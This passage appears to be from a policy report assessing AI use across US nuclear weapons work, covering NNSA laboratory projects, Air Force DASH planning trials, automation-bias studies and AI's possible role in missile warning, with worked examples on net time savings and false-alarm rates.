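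The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) plans to use AI at nearly every stage of a warhead's life. Its *AI National Defense Strategy* (2024) lists goals of designing future warheads faster, making production plants more efficient and learning more from simulations and experiments. Most of the projects are recent, and nearly all the savings that NNSA's laboratories describe are still only expected.

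**Warhead modelling.** An OpenAI model was running on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer by August 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified it as o3, a language model that reasons in steps before it answers. Los Alamos had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year, so researchers can use the model on secret work. Researchers use the machine to study how plutonium ages, among other subjects, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*. This matters because the plutonium in existing warheads is decades old and the United States no longer tests them.

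Any time saved here would be hard to measure. A language model might help a physicist write simulation code in a morning instead of a week, and the laboratory could time that step. But the simulation still has to run, and somebody still has to compare its results with experiments. If the physicist uses the spare days to run more simulations, the laboratory gets better science at the same cost.

Section 3117 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which became law in December 2025, allows NNSA to spend its money for AI research, applications and computing hardware only in support of its nuclear security missions. Other agencies may still run their own national security AI programmes. NNSA may help an agency outside the Department of Energy if that agency pays the full cost, including infrastructure and utilities, and the work does not interfere with the nuclear mission.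 The law doesn't require NNSA to show that AI saves time or money. The full-cost rule may indirectly help with estimating savings, though, because a laboratory that bills an outside agency for AI computing has to work out what the computing costs, and an honest estimate of savings needs the same figure.

**Digital copies of weapons.** Engineers at Sandia are trying to replace paper drawings with a "digital thread", a single linked set of digital records that follows each part from its requirements through production and testing. According to Sandia Lab News' *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence* (2026), one AI assistant would correct formatting errors and missing parameters in design files, which slip through quality review and delay the part. Another would flag possibly sensitive information before a file goes to the classification office, which would still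 do its normal review. The team also wants AI to turn written requirements into engineering models.

These are good candidates for measurement. The laboratory presumably knows how often a design file comes back for correction and how long the correction takes, and both numbers should fall if the assistant works. The classification tool's effect is harder to measure, because a reviewer who knows that software has already checked a file may read it less carefully. The work will take a couple of years, and the Sandia engineers have not reported any results yet.

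**Inspection.** Sandia also makes ceramic components for weapons. Its operators, who take one to two years to train, look for tiny defects in them through a microscope. Sandia National Laboratories' *AI’s eyes to help with component inspections* describes a new process that the laboratory planned to have running by early autumn 2026. Scanners will image the ceramic blocks before machining, so that Sandia doesn't spend money finishing a flawed block. For finished parts, software will highlight possible defects on a screen for an operator to check.

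The new process combines earlier scanning with AI highlighting. Scanning the blocks earlier could save money even if a person examined every image without AI. To find out what the AI adds, Sandia would have to compare operators using the new scanners with and without the highlighting.

The time saved also depends on how much of each image the operator checks. Jesse Adamczyk, the engineer leading the project, said that if the AI misses a defect, "the operator will catch it". To do that, the operator must look at the whole image, including the parts where the software found nothing, which takes almost as long as an ordinary inspection. An operator who looks only at the highlighted spots will be much faster but will pass whatever the AI missed. Relying on the highlights in this way would be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sandia could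 measure this bias by adding parts with known defects to the line without telling operators.

The Kansas City plant (KCNSC), which makes most of the non-nuclear components of US warheads, has finished a two-year upgrade that it calls a Smart Factory. Nearly 1,800 employees can see the status of more than 20,000 work orders, and they have made over 300,000 scans at 400 kiosks that track parts across the floor. These figures measure how much people use the system, not how many hours it saves. Most of the system isn't obviously AI, and a tool that compares images to spot problems early is still in development.

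Kansas City does have a usable measure of output, since its head, Eric Wollerman, said in May 2026 that the plant had delivered 277,000 components in the previous year (Exchange Monitor, 2026). If it also published labour hours and rejected parts, anyone could check whether output per hour rose as AI arrived, provided the mix of components stayed similar. At the same event Kim Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore, said projects that now take 15 years should take about five, which is a goal for the whole system. She and Wollerman agreed that AI would have a key role in the improvement, but neither said how much of the time saved would come from AI.

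NNSA's one finished example is Aires Tide, an experimental vehicle for flight tests. When NNSA announced it in June 2026, the agency said that AI, powerful computers and 3D printing had taken it from design to flight testing on a "sharply compressed timeline" and at lower cost (NNSA 2026). This is better evidence than a forecast because the vehicle exists, but it doesn't show how much of the saving came from AI. NNSA changed at least three things at once, and 3D printing alone can save months on a one-off object by removing the need for special tooling. A proof of concept probably also faces fewer requirements than a part for the stockpile.

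Staff are enthusiastic about AI. At a two-day summit that drew more than 600 people, Sandia's Brad Boswell said that "solutions that were taking hours can take seconds", according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia accelerates AI innovation for nuclear deterrence*. He may well be right about particular tasks, since language models can draft a report in seconds. But NNSA's largest delays are in major construction projects. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) put cost overruns on these projects at $4.8 billion and their combined delays at 30 years, up from $2.1 billion and 9 years in 2023. GAO attributes the overruns and delays to management problems, vendors and the price of inputs. Drafting reports faster would do little about most of these causes.

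### From time saved to net saving

Claims such as "hours to seconds" cover only the time the machine takes. People also have to check the output and correct mistakes that the checks miss. Suppose an engineer takes 10 hours to compile a part's history by hand and an AI tool takes 1 hour, an apparent saving of 90 percent. Checking the result against the original records takes another 4 hours. If 5 percent of the checked results still contain a mistake that is found later and takes 20 hours to correct, that adds an average of 1 hour per task. The total is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 hours, so the tool saves 4 hours, or 40 percent.

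In general, if the old method takes *B* hours, the tool takes *T*, checking takes *C*, and a fraction *p* of results need *R* hours of rework:

net saving = *B* − (*T* + *C* + *pR*)

With these numbers, the saving disappears once *p* reaches 25 percent, because a quarter of 20 hours is 5 hours, which brings the total back to 10. The table shows what happens if staff cut checking from 4 hours to 1. All figures are invented for illustration.

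| Method | Tool or manual work | Checking | Results needing rework | Average rework | Total | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 10 hours | Included | Included | Included | 10 hours | None |
| AI, as advertised | 1 hour | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1 hour | 90% |
| AI, careful checks | 1 hour | 4 hours | 5% | 1 hour | 6 hours | 40% |
| AI, quick checks | 1 hour | 1 hour | 20% | 4 hours | 6 hours | 40% |
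| AI, quick checks and poor data | 1 hour | 1 hour | 40% | 8 hours | 10 hours | None |

Careful and quick checks produce the same saving, but the quick checks let through four times as many mistakes. A manager who tracks only hours would not see this difference. It may not matter for office paperwork, but it matters a great deal for a record of whether a missile part is safe to keep in service. The formula also understates the difference, because it counts only the mistakes that somebody eventually finds.

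Saving staff time doesn't necessarily save money. The Army told GAO that it had "realigned" 5,324 maintenance hours on Blackhawk helicopters to higher priorities, and Sandia plans to reassign its inspectors to other work. This helps organisations that are short of skilled people, but it doesn't reduce their payroll. Many of the dollar figures are for "cost avoidance", which relies on an estimate of what the service would have spent without the tool, so they are only as accurate as that estimate.

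### A fair test for the Minuteman III agent

The Air Force could test fairly cheaply whether its proposed agent saves time or money. A sound trial needs a baseline, a comparison group, an error count and the total cost, and the 410 age-out risks would provide plenty of cases.

Before anyone installs the tool, staff would record how long they take to assess a sample of the risks by hand. The Air Force would then divide the 410 risks at random into two groups of 205. One team would assess the first group with the agent, and an equally experienced team would assess the second with the existing 60 systems. The teams would swap methods halfway through, so that a difference in their speed wouldn't favour either method. Random assignment would spread the difficult parts across both groups, so regression to the mean wouldn't distort the comparison. It would also stop a general improvement, like the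 fall in B-52 cannibalisation, from counting in the tool's favour. If assessment times typically vary by about half their average, groups of this size would probably reveal a difference of 14 percent or more, and a tool that saves less than that may not be worth buying.

Engineers would check a random sample of assessments against the original drawings and records, without knowing which method produced each assessment. They should separately count sound parts listed as worn out, which would waste money on replacements, and worn-out parts listed as sound, which could leave a missile that doesn't work. The Air Force could also plant a few false entries in copies of the records to see whether the agent or its users notice them.

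The total cost would include the licence, training, security approval and cleaning up data in 60 systems. The clean-up could be the largest cost, and it complicates the comparison because tidy records would also speed up the people working by hand. If much of the gain comes from the clean-up, the Air Force might do nearly as well with an ordinary database. Adding a third team that uses the cleaned data but no AI would test this.

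A trial lasting a few months could not show whether the tool helps the missile last until 2050. To find out, the Air Force would have to log every parts shortage for several years, recording whether the agent, Air's platform or a member of staff detected it first, and how much warning each gave.

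## Do AI planning tools lead to better decisions or only faster ones?

Crisis plans are harder to check than an AI tool's assessment of a missile part, which an engineer can compare with the original drawings. Planners have no correct answer to compare with, so it is harder to tell whether software has improved their work or only sped it up. In US Air Force trials, AI tools drafted plans many times faster than people did, and in one trial the best tool's plans were also more often workable. Such plans don't necessarily lead commanders to make better decisions, and the experiments that bear on this are less encouraging.

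### Speed, quality and time to decide

"Decision advantage" can mean that the staff produce options sooner, that they produce better options, or that the leader has more time to choose. A tool can deliver any one of these without the others. For example, it might draft ten plans in a minute that are all bad, or take as long as the staff would but find a route they overlooked.

Faster drafting gives a leader more time if the deadline is outside anyone's control and the draft is what is holding up the decision. A missile's flight time is such a deadline. Better software in the attacking country doesn't shorten it, so any minute saved in staff work goes to the president. But planning tools would save few of those minutes, because the options already exist and most of the time is spent assessing the warning and assembling the conference.

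Drafting matters more in a slower crisis that calls for a new option. The deadline then usually depends on the adversary's next move, and the adversary may be speeding up too. Suppose the adversary makes a new move every six hours and the US staff need two hours to prepare a response, which leaves the president four hours to decide. If only the US staff become four times faster, the president gains an hour and a half. If both sides become four times faster, the adversary moves every 90 minutes and the staff take 30, so the president has only one hour, three hours less than before, even though the software sped up the staff's work as promised.

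Commanders may also use the saved time to do more. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting software. Twenty people using it matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, it reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and US forces struck thousands of targets in a short time. This large gain in output doesn't show that anyone thought longer about each target. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives a hypothetical example in which people find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. Unless the number of reviewers also grows, each target gets far less attention. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*,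 from the Canadian research institute CIGI, makes the same point about recommendations that arrive faster than people can question them.

Checking takes time too. If a leader must decide within a window *W*, the software takes *G* to draft *n* options, and the staff need *C* to check each one, then

time to decide = *W* − (*G* + *nC*)

AI makes *G* very small, but it also tends to make *n* larger.

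### The DASH trials

The most detailed public measurements come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of short Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. In each, software developers work beside battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, and build tools for one part of the managers' job. The Air Force held three experiments in 2025, all on conventional missions.

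| Trial | Task | People without AI | AI tools | Quality of the AI output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1 | Staff decisions in a conflict scenario | Baseline run with existing tools | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Officially "on par" with people, but some plans would not have worked |
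| DASH 3 | Courses of action across air, sea, space and cyber | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans viable | Under 1 minute | 97% viable for the best tool |

All these results come from the Air Force, which scored the DASH 3 plans itself. Seven software teams, six of them from industry, took part in each of DASH 2 and DASH 3. The official accounts don't give the number of people who planned by hand, so outsiders can't work out how much of the difference might be due to chance.

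ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* reports that crews in DASH 1 worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the AI prototypes. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the seven-fold speedup. If the same people did both runs, practice would explain some of the improvement, though probably not most of it.

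In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. At about 300 solutions per problem, an officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to review one vendor's solutions to a single problem.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude gave the more modest figure of ten plans in eight seconds. He also said that some of the plans weren't viable, and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Subtle errors take longer to find. If the staff check all ten plans, they can spend about 95 seconds on each before the AI method takes as long as writing three plans by hand (assuming that people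 check their own plans as they write them). According to the official account, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. That may well be right, but it is an estimate of what a corrected tool would have done.

DASH 3 is the only one of the three in which the Air Force reported that AI plans were clearly better. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems ranging from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel. The figures of 97 and 48 percent come from Henley's official article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which also describes the tools as "up to 90% faster". That would cut 19 minutes to about two, not to under one. Perhaps the two speed figures refer to different tools.

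The comparison was hard on the human operators. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems, put them under stress and had them read about 20 pages of new material beforehand. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool, meanwhile, had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them, and the "under one minute" figure excludes this human work.

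The 97 percent is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 percent is for the human plans in general. Comparing the average tool with the average crew, or the best with the best, would be fairer. Even so, the gap is large. An experienced crew on a familiar problem would surely do better than 48 percent, but it would still need minutes for what the software does in seconds. DASH 3 is decent evidence that AI can help people with problems outside their training, which is useful because crises often produce such problems.

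None of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. If every step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take about four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would shorten it by 7 percent. The drafts also need finishing, and Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some as "about 80% solutions".

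The Air Force has continued the series, most recently with a joint crew led by a member of the Space Force. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes data on the operators' workload but does not give planning times or the share of plans that were usable.

### What carries over to nuclear planning

Some of the work is similar, because a nuclear planner adapting an option also has to match weapons to targets within limits of range, fuel and timing. Software that does this for conventional strikes could probably be trained to do it for nuclear ones. DASH therefore makes Cotton's hope of going from "a couple of hours" to "a couple of minutes" more believable for a first draft. It also makes it plausible that Reed's logistics planners are working "faster and sooner".

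The measure of quality carries over less well to nuclear planning. DASH 3's scorers judged whether a plan was "viable and tactically valid". They could establish whether an aircraft had enough fuel, but no scorer can look up whether an adversary would recognise a limited nuclear strike as limited, which is a far more important question about a nuclear option.

Nuclear planning also has a stricter baseline. The DASH tools were compared with plans that tired people had written in 19 minutes, but a new nuclear option would be compared with prepared ones that planners may have checked for months. A commander who picks one plan at random from a tool with 97 percent validity has a 3 percent chance of picking a bad one. That risk might be acceptable when the alternative plans are valid only about half the time, as in DASH 3, but it would not meet the "always/never" requirement.

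Finally, the DASH tools worked on unclassified and, in the best case, carefully cleaned data, while Cotton's staff were still typing in their data by hand in 2024.

### Who follows bad advice, and who ignores good advice?

A planning tool improves a decision only if its user accepts the good suggestions and rejects the bad ones. Automation bias leads people to accept too many suggestions, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject even sound ones.

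Kahn and colleagues measured both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then heard an opinion described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

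In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. The advice was correct in about half of those trials. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets, less than half the 18.2 percent for civilians.

Military training is a plausible explanation, but it isn't established, because the cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who would make these errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which used a larger sample of 9,000 adults, had found that experience did matter. A little knowledge of AI tended to produce too much trust, and greater knowledge tended to reduce it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average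 military right now".

The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent of the time when told that testing was still under way. Relying more on a better-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the description carried no information, because the researchers made both kinds of adviser right or wrong at random. A certificate on a nuclear planning tool could influence users in the same way, so it needs to be accurate.

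Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. These figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion, because the researchers counted people who kept their first answer after correct advice, apparently including those whose first answer was already right and so matched the advice. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds, four of the nine conditions).

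*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a replica of a real targeting system, provides better evidence of aversion. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They were more reluctant to approve a strike when the recommendation came from the AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, says they found no automation bias but warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. The study also measured whether people approved strikes, which doesn't show whether they approved the right ones.

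The closest evidence on national strategic decisions concerns attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when people kept some control over it, and when there was international oversight. These preferences are reasonable, but officers may behave differently when they have only ten minutes left to decide.

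### Time pressure and better displays

Time pressure seems to make people rely more on AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, tested 28 participants who assessed cases with AI advice, both with and without a time limit. Their average shift towards the advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). That is a modest increase of about an eighth, in a small study of civilians. A nuclear crisis would be much more stressful than a timed laboratory task, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow in proportion.

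Designers often hope that a better display will help people tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this with an AI whose advice was right 75 percent of the time. Across the whole experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of trials, and in about two-thirds of those cases the AI had been right. Richer displays made people more willing to follow it, whether it was right or wrong:

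| | Plainest display | Richest display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed correct advice, when the AI was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice, when the AI was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Good outcomes, as a share of all trials | 61.7% | 66.9% |

The last row adds the trials in which people followed good advice to those in which they overrode bad advice. The richer display raised the total because the AI was usually right. Even with that display, people did worse than the 75 percent they would have achieved by always following the AI's advice.

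This doesn't mean that people should always follow the advice, because following bad advice and rejecting good advice may not do equal harm. With the richest display, the share of all trials in which participants rejected good advice fell by 7.2 percentage points, but the share in which they followed bad advice rose by 2 points. If following bad advice does more than 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the plain display is better, even though it produces fewer good outcomes. That ratio may be close to one for office work, but it could be enormous for advice about using nuclear weapons.

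### When the model does not know

Some language models also give confident answers when they should express uncertainty, and a test that counts only correct answers doesn't reveal this.

Suppose an analyst asks two models the same 100 questions and each answers 70 correctly. The first answers 60 percent of the remaining 30 incorrectly and declines to answer the rest, so it gives 18 wrong answers, about one in five of all the answers it gives. The second answers only 10 percent of the remaining 30 incorrectly and declines the rest, so it gives 3 wrong answers, or about one in 24. Both models score 70, but the second is much safer to rely on, and a buyer who compares only the scores could easily choose the first.

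A planning tool that draws on a fixed set of verified documents should produce fewer invented facts than one that relies on its training alone. The DASH 3 tools worked this way, and Ohlund's team observed no invented facts. But a crisis is likely to raise questions that the documents don't cover.

In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer a question. They almost stopped declining once they had access to AI advice, even though the advice was usually wrong. They also made more errors and felt more confident. Paying them for accuracy made them somewhat more careful, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. This matters for a missile attack conference, where telling the others that the answer isn't known yet may be the most useful thing an officer can do.

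### Why reading a summary is not an independent check

A human in the loop is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, which depends on what that person can see. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short videos of a possible threat and asked them whether to shoot. Some videos carried labels like those of an AI system, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The cadets could see whether the person was holding a rifle or a camera, and the researchers had warned them that labels might be inaccurate. With 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that people can resist a machine's error when they can see the raw evidence.

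A leader who reads an AI summary of 200 intelligence reports hasn't seen the underlying evidence. They might notice a claim that contradicts what they already know, but if the summary describes troop movements and omits a line saying that the source has been unreliable, they can't tell that the caveat is missing.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI drops an important caveat from 5 percent of its summaries, and that an analyst who reads the original reports overlooks such a caveat 10 percent of the time. If the two errors are unrelated, both miss it in 0.5 percent of cases. If the analyst reads only the summary, the figure stays at 5 percent, even though a person approved every summary. In practice the errors would be partly related, since a badly written report can confuse both, so the benefit of reading the originals would be smaller. A second AI model that reads only the first one's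 summary adds almost nothing, because it cannot see the missing caveat either. US missile warning already uses independent checks by requiring two sources that rely on different physics.

Reading the original reports uses up much of the time the summary saved. A president with 12 minutes can't do it, but analysts further down the chain can. They could read some of the reports and write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's version, much as the West Point cadets gave an answer before hearing the adviser's. Their staff would then also have a running count of how often the analysts and the AI disagreed, and which was right.

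## Could AI make missile warning more reliable?

A more reliable missile warning system would reduce the chance of nuclear war, whereas AI in maintenance or planning is mainly meant to save time, at some added risk. An AI tool that prevented one false alarm from leading to a launch would be worth more than all the labour savings in the nuclear enterprise. Whether a tool can do this depends on where it is used in the warning process and whether it leaves the existing cross-checks intact.

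### From a hot spot to a conference

US warning satellites compare the heat of a suspected launch with signatures from earlier launches, and ground radars then provide a second check. The radar check comes within minutes for a missile from a submarine near the coast, and several minutes later for one from a distant silo. The Senate investigation *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) called this use of two physical effects "dual phenomenology".

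The design is still in use, although its original hardware is gone. According to Space Operations Command, then part of the US Space Force, the unit responsible for missile warning operated three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar in September 2025. A year later the Space Force retired the last two satellites of a series that dated from 1970, and it is preparing to field a new generation, as Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*.

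People decide what the data mean, and Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences they held to do so. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless heat sources, sensor adjustments and the like, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms went on to the next level, which brought in senior commanders. None had ever reached the last level, which includes the president.

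In one of those four cases the sensors had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit, and in another they had detected a Soviet training launch on an unusual path. In the other two, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that assesses warnings, showed attacks that no sensor had detected.

### Sorting missiles from noise

The best measurements of AI in missile warning come from the lowest level of this process, where operators distinguish missiles from other heat sources. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). That implies five or six real launches a month, presumably tests, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars.

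Northrop Grumman developed machine-learning software that examines dozens of features of each track, such as its speed and altitude. Sodders reports that in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the software removed 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real one. The same rate on live data would cut the operators' monthly list from 6,500 events to about 1,300. The project's budget was $5.4 million, tiny by the standards of nuclear modernisation.

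The absence of missed missiles is limited evidence that the tool is reliable. Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real launches, but if the mix resembled live data, only about 83 were. A tool that misses 3 percent of real launches would still have about an 8 percent chance of detecting all 83.

The software's value also depends on whether operators still see the tracks it rejects. A Northrop manager told the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software would show an operator each doubtful track and leave the decision to them. Sodders says the aim is to reduce the number of false events that operators see. If operators still check every rejected track, they can catch the software's mistakes, but it saves them less work. The Space Force planned to accept the software in early 2025, but no public announcement appears to confirm that it did.

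Agahi suggests that AI could also compare a suspected launch with known infrared signatures, or identify a broken sensor from its odd readings. A model monitoring many sensors at once might detect an unusual track sooner than an operator could.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and two other command posts falsely showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Bomber crews went to their aircraft, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post left without the president (Wright, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, 2015). Staff contacted the radar sites, which had detected nothing. Leaders took six minutes to decide against retaliation, after satellite data had also failed to confirm the attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

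The false alarm occurred when NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack and the simulated data somehow got into the live display. People usually say that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), drawing on declassified documents, calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but officials refused for lack of funds. After the incident it got a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

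At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos.

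Bomber crews started their engines, but within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater list three clues: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. The fault recurred three days later while NORAD was trying to find it.

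On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles launched from the United States. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had orders to pass such a warning up the chain of command, but he judged it to be false. His main reason, according to Physics Today, was that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. He could not be sure until about 23 minutes after the alarm, when the missiles should have landed. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust.

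Better filtering of sensor data might have helped in 1983, but it would not have helped in 1979 or 1980, because those errors arose after the data had left the sensors.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the American incidents were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the data. GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements may be right, since starting a bomber's engines is many steps short of a nuclear attack. But each further step leaves less time to find the mistake.

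### Would an AI have caught the 1979 error?

Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, thinks AI could not make missile warning more reliable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), he argues that an AI combining all the early-warning sensor data would "almost certainly" have interpreted the training-tape incident as a real attack. A realistic training tape contains, by definition, all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so someone has to check other information to recognise it as false.

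Lin's argument holds for an AI that receives the same processed data as the NORAD displays. The displays gave the officers no sign that the warning was false either, so they asked the radar sites. But an AI with its own direct lines to the satellites and radars would have received data showing a mass attack on one feed and nothing on the others, and could have reported the conflict within seconds. "Almost certainly" is too strong for that design. Lin's argument would hold again, though, if a test put simulated data into every sensor feed at once, because the feeds would all agree.

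The way developers would have to train such a model strengthens Lin's argument. Nobody has recordings of a nuclear attack, so they would use simulations, and the 1979 training tape was also a simulation. Its data might fit the pattern the model had learned more closely than data from a real attack would.

| Outside information | What it would have shown in 1979 | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct reports from each satellite station and radar | No missiles, while the displays showed hundreds or more | Simulated data in every feed would look consistent |
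| A log of current tests, and a label on all simulated data | Attack-simulation software was running at NORAD | Software can drop the label, and a real attack could come during a test |
| Intelligence about the adversary's forces and politics | Fairly low tension | A surprise attacker would try to look calm, and in a crisis this information makes a false alarm more believable |
| Reports of nuclear detonations | None when the missiles should have landed | They come too late for a president who wants to launch before impact |

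The direct reports and the test log would have been the most useful, and neither needs AI. NORAD's repairs were also ordinary engineering. It changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning, added automatic checks on outgoing messages, and installed a display of what it was sending, which its staff could not see before. These repairs dealt with the known faults, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found four years later that false events had not stopped.

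AI could help most with the intelligence reports, since there are far too many for a duty officer to read in a few minutes. But these reports are also the hardest to interpret, and Lin considers AI better suited to tasks with a clear right answer than to judging an adversary's intentions.

### Why most alarms from a good detector are false

Real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose one ambiguous event in a million is a real attack, and a detector recognises 99.9 percent of attacks but wrongly raises an alarm for 0.1 percent of harmless events. Over a million events, it will probably detect the one attack but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 1,000 will be correct.

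In general, if a fraction *p* of events are attacks, the detector recognises a fraction *d* of them, and it raises an alarm for a fraction *f* of harmless events, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table applies this to several designs, using only illustrative inputs. In designs with two sensors, the system raises an alarm only if both report an attack.

| Design | False alarms per million events | Share of alarms that are real |
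| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| One sensor with ten times fewer false positives | 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| Two independent sensors with the original error rate | 1 | About 1 in 2 |
| Two sensors, where 1% of one's false alarms also appear on the other | 10 | About 1 in 11 |
| Two sensors feeding one model that errs on both together | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Adding an independent sensor of the same quality helps much more than cutting the existing sensor's false positives tenfold, because the two sensors' error rates multiply. If each gives a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time, both will do so together one time in a million. That gain disappears if a single model processes both feeds and makes the same mistake on both.

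AI looks much more useful for missile warning if each sensor has its own tool. If separate tools cut both sensors' error rates tenfold and the errors stayed independent, there would be one false alarm per 100 million events, and about 99% of alarms would be real.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that one event in a million is a real attack. That rate would mean one attack in about 13,000 years if applied to the 78 possible threats that officers assessed in 1979. If applied to today's 6,500 potential missile events a month, it would mean one every 13 years, which is far too often, since there has been no nuclear attack in more than half a century of satellite warning. The true share of attacks among these raw events must therefore be lower, which makes a single detector's alarms even less reliable.

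In a crisis, an ambiguous event is more likely to be a real attack. If one such event in 1,000 were real, about half of the alarms from the single sensor in the example would be correct. A president would therefore have good reason to take the same alarm more seriously during a crisis, which would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

### One model or two?

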